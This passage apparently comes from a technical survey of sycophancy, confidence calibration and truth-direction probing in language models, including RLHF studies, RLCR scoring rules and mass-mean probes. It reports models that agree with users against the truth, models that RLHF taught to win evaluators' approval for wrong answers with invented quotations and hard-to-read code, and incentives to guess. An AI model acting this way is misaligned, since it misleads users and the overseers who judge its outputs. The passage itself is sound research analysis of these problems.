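The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fairly well, but in Chatbot Arena the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The preference seems to depend a great deal on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do.

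A weak preference can also have a large effect. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. If a reward model learned exactly this preference and nothing else distinguished the replies, the reward gap would be $\ln(35.5/24.9) \approx 0.35$. Ideal tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ would then multiply the odds of agreement by about 35. This calculation illustrates the amplification but does not forecast its size, because real replies differ in many other ways and the agreeable ones may have been preferred for other reasons.

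Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement over correction. For each prompt in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from. Since the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, whether tuning increases sycophancy overall will depend on the mix of prompts and the size of the differences in reward.

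### Approval without correctness

Raters may also approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, Llama-2-7B answered two-option questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. The researchers used two reward models for this task, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the second, a coding model wrote programs for problems from the APPS dataset. It earned a reward if its code passed the two simplest tests, because the human evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

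The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without being told which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
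| Stories, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After RLHF, the story model invented more convincing quotations and contradicted itself less. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

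Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The training program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the experiment with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer Llama model and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little and its accuracy stayed near chance.

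The critics reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations, though the same kind of cutting affected about a third of the prompts in the programming task. Their criticism still limits what the original result supports. Wen and colleagues showed that a model can learn to win approval for wrong answers when neither it nor the reward model has the relevant information. That failure is real and may well matter for tasks that no rater can check, but the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the information is available.

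### Sycophancy before and after tuning

If sycophancy came from preference tuning, base models should show little of it. Published measurements of this conflict, partly because they come from different tests. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, ran the same tests on 13 models from five families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found that agreeing with a claim in the prompt and giving in to an objection have different origins.

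The first test put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. The researchers measured the model's lead (the log-odds of its own answer over the suggested one) and the push (how much the claim reduced that lead). The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

How often a model changes its answer therefore depends on both how far a claim moves it and how confident it was to begin with. A push of 1 in log-odds overturns a 60 to 40 split, where the lead is 0.41, but not a 92 to 8 split, where it is 2.4. In these families, post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of about two to twenty. A tuned model could thus change its answer less often than its base model even though the claim moved it just as far. Overconfidence can hide sycophancy on this kind of test, and it also makes wrong answers harder to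 correct.

The base models already responded to claims, and a professor's statement moved them more than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The ranking of sources by influence stayed nearly the same after post-training. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. Much of the response in this test may therefore be a tendency to repeat an option letter that has just appeared, rather than deference.

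In the second test, the model answered first and the user then objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Base models mostly kept their correct answers, and almost never changed them on the fifth of questions where the correct answer had the largest lead. The released tuned models changed more than half of the correct answers with the smallest leads and between 6% and 52% of those with the largest. When the user instead named a different answer, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

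This tendency to abandon an answer was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, the fine-tuned version gave way most often and DPO reduced the tendency, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage. So preference tuning can reduce or increase the tendency, and isn't always where it starts. Comparisons with base models need some caution because these models don't normally hold conversations. A base model may keep its answer simply because it continues the pattern of the text.

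Blank, Ying and colleagues describe another possible cause of sycophancy in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They challenged models' answers to MMLU questions with 11 prompts, including "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". They found that preference tuning could increase agreement even when the preference data had nothing to do with agreeing, depending on which model had written the replies. A model's sycophancy therefore doesn't prove that any rater rewarded it.

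Sycophancy also varies with the surrounding conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Measurements from short prompts with an anonymous user may therefore understate sycophancy in assistants that remember their users.

### Telling overconfidence from approval-seeking

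Calibration error can't settle whether a model seeks approval, because training on correct answers can also cause overconfidence, as it did in the RLVR stage of Tülu 3. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* has another example. A heavier version of its fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a Tülu model from 62% to 83% on questions like those in training. Its ECE was 0.090, almost four times that of the lighter version, even though the heavier training included a penalty for miscalibration. (The gain in accuracy is surprisingly large for 3,000 examples and didn't carry over to a different test.)

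A better test is whether a model's errors change with the user's stated view. Suppose two models each get 30 of 100 questions wrong and state 90% confidence throughout, so both have an ECE of 0.20. Researchers then repeat the questions, with the user first endorsing a wrong answer to each. One model still gets the same 30 wrong. The other gets 60 wrong, and its new errors are the answers the user endorsed. The first-round calibration scores couldn't have distinguished these models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, similarly recommends varying the user's position and measuring agreement, correctness and calibration separately.

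However, a model can reasonably move some way towards a user's answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that conformity depends on how uncertain the model is. Suppose that on two-option questions, users who state an answer are right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If a calibrated model gives its own answer a 60% probability and the user states the other, the odds that the model's answer is right fall from 1.5 to $1.5 \times 3/7 \approx 0.64$, and a model that tracks truth should switch. If it started at 95%, its confidence should fall only to 89%, and it should keep its answer.

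The response should therefore be smaller when the model has good reason to be confident and when the user is less reliable. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found little sign that the user's reliability mattered. An unsupported opinion led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed this rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points for any model.

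Yao and colleagues found that models differ in how much their confidence in an answer affects whether they give it up. When a user named a wrong alternative, Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up nearly all of the correct answers it was least sure of, but only about a quarter of those it was surest of. Every tuned version of OLMo 2 gave up all of the correct answers it was surest of. Treating the user's claim as evidence could justify this only if the user were almost never wrong.

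## Training a model to report calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward calibration directly. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that targets confidence as the leading way to make models' responses more reliable. The method works well on questions like those in training and less well on others. Once training has rewarded low calibration error, that measure is weaker evidence about whether the model tracks truth or approval.

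### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, so tuning a model to do well on these tests doesn't reward abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

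Penalising wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining still scores 0. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth

$$p - (1-p)L$$

on average. To make this positive only when $p$ is above a chosen threshold $t$, set

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% threshold.) With a penalty of 3, a guess with a 10% chance of being right loses 2.6 points on average.

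Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

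The same experiment shows how accuracy scores discourage caution. When GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed, its wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. Its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the more careful version lower.

### A reward for the right number

A penalty with one threshold teaches a model only when to answer. If the threshold is 75%, the model gets the same score for an answer whether its confidence is 76% or 99%. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but ECE is not, because a model can get a perfect ECE by always stating its overall accuracy.

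Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to the usual reward for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

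$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the best report is the true chance of being right. The table shows the expected reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

A model that states the true chance $p$ that its answer is right receives an average reward of $p^2$. This reward rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that the average reward is highest when the model chooses that answer and states its true chance of being right.

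There is a close link between this reward and the penalties for wrong answers. Multiply the penalty scheme's scores by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$. A model that answers at every threshold below $q$ and abstains at every threshold above it collects

$$2\int_0^q (a-t)\,dt = 2aq - q^2 = a - (q-a)^2$$

where the factor of 2 only sets the scale, and the last step uses $a^2 = a$. RLCR therefore amounts to applying the penalties at all thresholds at once.

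The reward for correctness is necessary because the Brier term alone would favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average when the model states 60%, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, brings the problem back even with the reward for correctness. The 60% answer then earns about $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.073$ on average, and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

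### Results on familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the training examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR. The classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The new tasks are six tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

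| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | New tasks, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model's accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1 in both settings, as we would expect if it stated nearly 100% confidence every time. On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and removed most of the calibration error. On new tasks, it roughly halved the RLVR model's calibration error, but the remaining average gap of 21 points is large. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68 suggests that the model had learned something about which answers were wrong, beyond stating lower confidence in general.

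The RLVR model never had to state a confidence during training, so part of the difference could come from the prompt. To check, the researchers gave it the RLCR prompt, which asks for an analysis of the answer's uncertainties. The model's ECE fell only to 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on new tasks. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to just 0.09 and 0.26. The reward therefore seems to matter much more than the prompt.

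Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy on mathematics (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. On new tasks, RLCR's ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for RLVR. The separate classifier matched RLCR's ECE in mathematics and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new tasks is often still high, and that a model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

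### Accuracy or consistency

A model can learn to predict its own errors by picking up on which kinds of question it gets wrong, or by reporting how settled its answer is, since more settled answers tend to be right more often. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish between the two.

They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. As with P(IK), the predictions came from a small output added to the network. The training target was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. They then compared the predictions with this accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the original model's probabilities were. For $M$ options and probabilities with entropy $H$,

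$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

The two measures differ most when a model is confidently wrong, as in these examples with four options.

| The original model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 |

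The researchers held out whole topics to vary how much the test questions differed from the training questions. The medical training questions excluded ophthalmology, for example, and those from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, excluded philosophy. In arithmetic, the held-out topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, which is much more similar to the training problems. The researchers also tested every model on the other datasets.

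Before training, the models' stated percentages barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on held-out topics averaged 0.73, though some of this gain may come from reading the added output instead of asking for a percentage. The next table shows how much more strongly the predictions correlated with accuracy than with consistency. A negative number means they correlated more strongly with consistency.

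| Training questions | Test questions | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Medicine and MMLU-Pro | −0.14 |
| Medicine or MMLU-Pro | Held-out topics from all datasets | −0.13 |

Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84) on held-out arithmetic, but more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81) on held-out medical topics. The trained model predicted high accuracy on many medical questions where the original model reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although the true accuracy was often lower.

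The order of learning supports the same conclusion. Over eight passes through the medical questions, the models' predictions first followed consistency. Later they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on held-out topics. Yax and colleagues compare a model at the later stage to an outside observer who has seen its results on particular topics and can predict its results on similar ones. They suggest that the ability to predict consistency carries over to new topics because a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth, and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

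One objection is that consistency is easy to calculate from the network's final layers, where the added output was attached. The researchers repeated the experiment with the output attached halfway through the network. Predictions still followed consistency on medicine and MMLU-Pro, so that result doesn't depend on reading the final layers. But the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic nearly disappeared, falling to 0.02. The correlation between a question's distance from the training data and what the predictions followed also fell, from 0.49 to 0.07. The finding about consistency is therefore more robust than the finding about accuracy.

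These models also had to predict their accuracy without reasoning and before giving an answer. A model trained with RLCR, by contrast, can review its work and may notice signs of a mistake that consistency misses. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence for this without any training. Two models were asked 100 TriviaQA questions. Their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. In 6 of the 17 errors, all the further samples agreed with the wrong answer. Stated confidence may therefore reflect more than consistency, though 17 errors are very few and three samples measure consistency only roughly.

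### Borrowing from the base model

Developers can also restore some calibration without training the model to report confidence. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this by mixing the weights of a base model and its tuned version. In the simplest form of merging, each new weight is

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

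Their main results use a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but the simple average showed the same pattern.

On MMLU-Pro, post-training raised the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.02 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.320 and an accuracy of 29.1%. A merge with $\lambda = 0.7$ lowered the ECE to 0.065 and raised accuracy to 33.0%, slightly above the base model's 31.5%. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, a merge with $\lambda = 0.9$ reduced ECE from 0.198 to 0.074 at about the same accuracy.

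These are the best mixtures for each test, so the small gains in accuracy may partly reflect the choice of $\lambda$. Merging also reversed some of the intended effects of post-training. As the share of base weights grew, the merged Gemma models followed instructions less well and became more toxic.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, used the base model to choose a temperature for the tuned model, which requires questions but no answer key and leaves the tuned model's weights unchanged. An earlier method, DACA, makes the tuned model's confidence match the base model's on questions where both choose the same answer. It excludes questions where they disagree because the tuned model may have learned something new, and matching the base model's lower confidence could then make it underconfident.

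Luo and colleagues found that when the base and tuned models agreed, their predictions stayed similar to each other across layers, and the tuned model mainly ended up more confident. When the models disagreed, their predictions separated sharply at an intermediate layer. The new method, Dual-Align, therefore also uses the disagreements. It measures how support for the chosen answer is spread over the layers after the split, and fits a temperature to make the tuned model's spread resemble the base model's.

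| Tuned model | ECE, no adjustment | DACA | Dual-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 |

A temperature fitted with an answer key did only a little better on the first two models, with ECEs of 0.015 and 0.023.

Both repairs work, which suggests that the base weights still hold usable information about uncertainty. This doesn't show that the tuned model uses that information when it answers. Merging produces a different model, and Dual-Align adjusts the probabilities from outside without changing any answer, so a user who reads only the tuned model's replies gets no benefit from Dual-Align. Dual-Align also takes only one number from the base model, so most of the information about which answers are doubtful must already be in the tuned model's probabilities.

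### Calibration as evidence after it has been rewarded

Training a model to report calibrated confidence helps users decide which answers to check, whatever the model tracks. But when the training reward included calibration, a low ECE is weaker evidence that the model tracks truth, because a model that tracks approval could also learn to state the confidence levels that get the most reward. On questions like those in training, either model should have a low ECE, so observing a low ECE barely changes the odds that the model tracks truth rather than approval.

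A proper scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts of whatever the grader counts as success. Suppose raters accept a popular falsehood 80% of the time and the less popular truth 30% of the time. If their approval sets $a$ in the RLCR reward, the best confidence to report for the falsehood is 80%, which earns an average reward of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The truth earns at most $0.3^2 = 0.09$ on average. The model's confidence would be well calibrated to rater approval, but the reward would favor the false answer. PPO-M and PPO-C are vulnerable to a similar problem.

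However, RLCR uses an answer key, and a reliable key reverses the incentives in this example. Stating the falsehood with 80% confidence scores -0.64, while stating the truth with full confidence scores 1. If training includes many questions on which people favour a wrong answer, this reward selects against tracking approval on those questions. A model that then does well on new questions of the same kind is tracking truth on them, even though training rewarded it for doing so.

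The strength of this reply depends on which facts the developer checks. No user favoured a wrong answer in the HotpotQA and mathematics training, so it did little to separate the two hypotheses. The results from Yax and colleagues suggest that, outside the checked topics, confidence may mostly reflect how strongly the model favours one answer. Such confidence would stay high if a user's opinion moved nearly all of the model's probability to a false answer. Researchers could test this by having users endorse wrong answers on topics outside the training data and measuring whether the model's stated confidence falls along with its accuracy.

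## Truth directions in base and tuned models

Training can change a model's answers and token probabilities without changing what the network has computed about the facts. Researchers can check for this by looking for a truth direction inside the network. In the open models they have compared, the direction for simple factual statements barely changes during post-training. But probes that work on such statements do badly when a tuned model changes its answer to agree with a user.

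### Finding a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced mass-mean probing, which needs only two averages. The researcher runs labelled statements through the model and records the activation vector $h_i$ at the end of each one. The truth direction $\theta$ is the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^- = \frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{i\ \text{true}} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n^-}\sum_{i\ \text{false}} h_i$$

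To classify a new statement, the probe subtracts the overall mean activation $\bar{h}$ and measures how far the result points along $\theta$:

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot (h - \bar{h})\big)$$

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 when the two places named belong together, like Paris and France, and −2 when they don't. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", the activations are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the direction is (2, 4). Adding the negated versions changes the means of the true and false statements to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the direction becomes (2, 0). The table shows the score $\theta \cdot h$ for each statement, where a positive score means "true" (the overall mean is zero in both cases).

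| Statement | Activation | Score, direction from the first two statements | Score, direction from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

In the first two statements, truth and association vary together, so the direction reflects both, and association has the larger effect. The probe then gets both negated statements wrong. Adding the negations cancels out association and leaves only truth. Real activations have thousands of unlabeled coordinates, so researchers can't tell in advance which other properties a direction reflects.

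Early probes failed in a similar way. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network that reads a model's activations, and applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30B. The probe was 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

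Later probes handled negation much better. In *Truth is universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that two directions together could account for earlier probes' failure on negated statements. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, and the other reverses for negated statements. Their classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

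Marks and Tegmark studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used statements that placed cities in countries, compared numbers or translated Spanish words, and some sets of statements contained negations. Negations help separate truth from likely wording. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns France the highest probability of any country, even though that makes the sentence false.

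In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. The direction separating true from false statements also seemed to depend on model size. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the directions were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter model.

A probe's accuracy can come partly from the wording of the statements. For example, a statement that begins "Ninety-six is larger than" is usually true, so a classifier can often guess correctly without using the second number. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this effect by training classifiers only on counts of short runs of characters and words. These classifiers were near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's sets but scored 0.97–0.99 on the number comparisons, so a probe's high accuracy within the number-comparison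 sets is very little evidence that it detects truth.

The transfer results hold up much better. When Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish translations, its accuracy was 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. If the text sets a floor of 0.49 and the highest possible score is 1, the probes covered

$$\frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.94$$

of the available range. On negated translations, a text classifier trained on cities scored 0.50 and the probes 0.96–0.99. This rules out the simplest explanation for transfer, but wording is only one property that can accompany truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

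Pretraining alone could plausibly produce such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds of passage can better predict the next statement. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed that a one-layer network trained on such data first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a direction. It also reported a matching pattern in pretrained language models. But if this is how the direction arises, a misconception that often appears in otherwise accurate text could fall on the "true" side.

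### The direction before and after post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used mass-mean probes to compare base models with their tuned versions. They mainly compared the base Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning (from the Tülu 3 project) and with Meta's fully tuned Instruct version. The truth directions in all three were very similar.

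They then tested whether a probe trained on the base model's activations could separate true from false statements using a tuned model's activations. They trained each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, which covered a new topic. The table gives the results for the Instruct model, with the base model's own accuracy for comparison.

| Test statements | Base model, own probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe | Steering Instruct, own direction | Steering Instruct, base direction |
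|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Home countries of inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

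The base model's probe did better than the Instruct model's probe on three of the six tests and was never more than about two points worse. On city statements, the base model's probe was far more accurate on the Instruct model's activations than on the base model's. Post-training may have made these statements easier to separate along a direction already present in the base model.

The last two columns come from steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations, or subtract it, and see how the output changes. The prompt gave four statements marked "TRUE" or "FALSE" and asked the model to mark a fifth. If $P$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" on false statements, and $\tilde{P}$ is the same quantity after steering towards "TRUE", the effect is

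$$\frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P}$$

An effect of 1 would mean the model became completely confident that the false statements were true. A model that moves from −0.9 to 0.8 covers 1.7 of the possible 1.9, an effect of about 0.89. The base model's direction steered the Instruct model about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B.

Unlike the truth direction, the direction for refusing requests did not transfer between the base and Instruct models. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The comparison can therefore detect changes from post-training, so the good transfer of the truth direction is evidence that post-training changed it very little.

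Post-training also left facts in much the same places in the model. Du and colleagues copied activations from a true statement into the processing of a false one, one position at a time, and recorded which copies moved the answer towards "TRUE". The resulting maps for the base and Instruct versions of Llama had correlations of at least 0.98 on every set of statements. Activations copied from the base model usually worked in the tuned one, but the reverse often failed, so post-training had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

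If the truth direction stays the same, the change in confidence must come from somewhere else. Entropy neurons were an obvious candidate because these units in the network's final layers rescale all the logits together while hardly affecting their order, much as a temperature does. Du and colleagues used the weights to pick out the ten clearest examples in each model. In five comparisons between a base and a tuned model, the two models shared eight to ten of these neurons, with very similar weights. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

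That conclusion is a little too strong. A neuron with the same output weights in both models has a different effect in each if earlier layers activate it more strongly in one, and the comparison didn't measure activity. The comparison does make it unlikely that post-training created a new set of entropy neurons. The source of the extra confidence is still unknown.

### Answers that agree with the user

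Du and colleagues used only simple statements that they supplied themselves. A preference-tuned model might treat these correctly and still give false answers of its own to please a user. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this case directly in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*.

One study built sets of statements for five kinds of truth: truth by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction and by ordinary ethical standards. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This result agrees with Du and colleagues' conclusion that tuned models keep a fairly general representation of truth.

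For sycophancy, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU and took its first answer as its belief. They then asked again, adding an invented biography of an expert who stated an answer. In the sycophantic cases, the model switched to the expert's different answer. In the matching honest cases, the expert gave the model's original answer and the model repeated it. The model agreed with the expert in both, so a probe couldn't tell them apart just by detecting agreement.

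Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did little better than chance on sycophantic answers, but the result depended on post-training. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on ordinary truths separated sycophantic from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves sycophantic answers away from other falsehoods in the network's representation, which may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

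The decline appeared in three Llama models of different sizes. In two Qwen models it appeared only when the researchers trained the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights, so the size of the decline may depend on the method. Even the base models' 0.74 is too low for a reliable detector.

The sycophantic answers may also not have been lies. When a model is unsure, switching to an expert's answer can be reasonable. The network might then represent the new answer as true, and a good truth probe would not flag it. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases where the first answer had a probability above 50%, and when they kept only cases where it was correct. Neither filter shows what the model computed after reading the expert's claim. The model switched on only 8.5% of questions and did so less often when it was more confident, which is as consistent with responding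 to evidence as with sycophancy.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest. Du and colleagues measured how a network represents a simple statement that someone else supplies, while Ying and colleagues measured how it represents its own answer after a user has stated a belief. Post-training can preserve a direction for simple facts while changing how that direction relates to the network's own answers after a user states a belief.

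*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a mechanism that would fit both results. It compares attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, in a base model and its tuned version. Post-training hardly changed the components that retrieve an answer, but it strengthened those that carry a user's stated opinion. The base model already had this mechanism, and tuning roughly doubled the average effect of the ten early heads that were strongest in the tuned model, from 0.051 to 0.116.

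### One probe for every kind of truth

A single direction can cover both facts and sycophantic answers, even when a probe trained on facts fails on sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their sets together did well on every one, including sycophantic answers.

Their explanation uses the angle between two probes' directions. The usual measure, cosine similarity, treats all coordinates alike, but activations hardly vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues weight the coordinates by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

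$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Take the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they seem to be nearly opposite. If the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between them, the weighted similarity is

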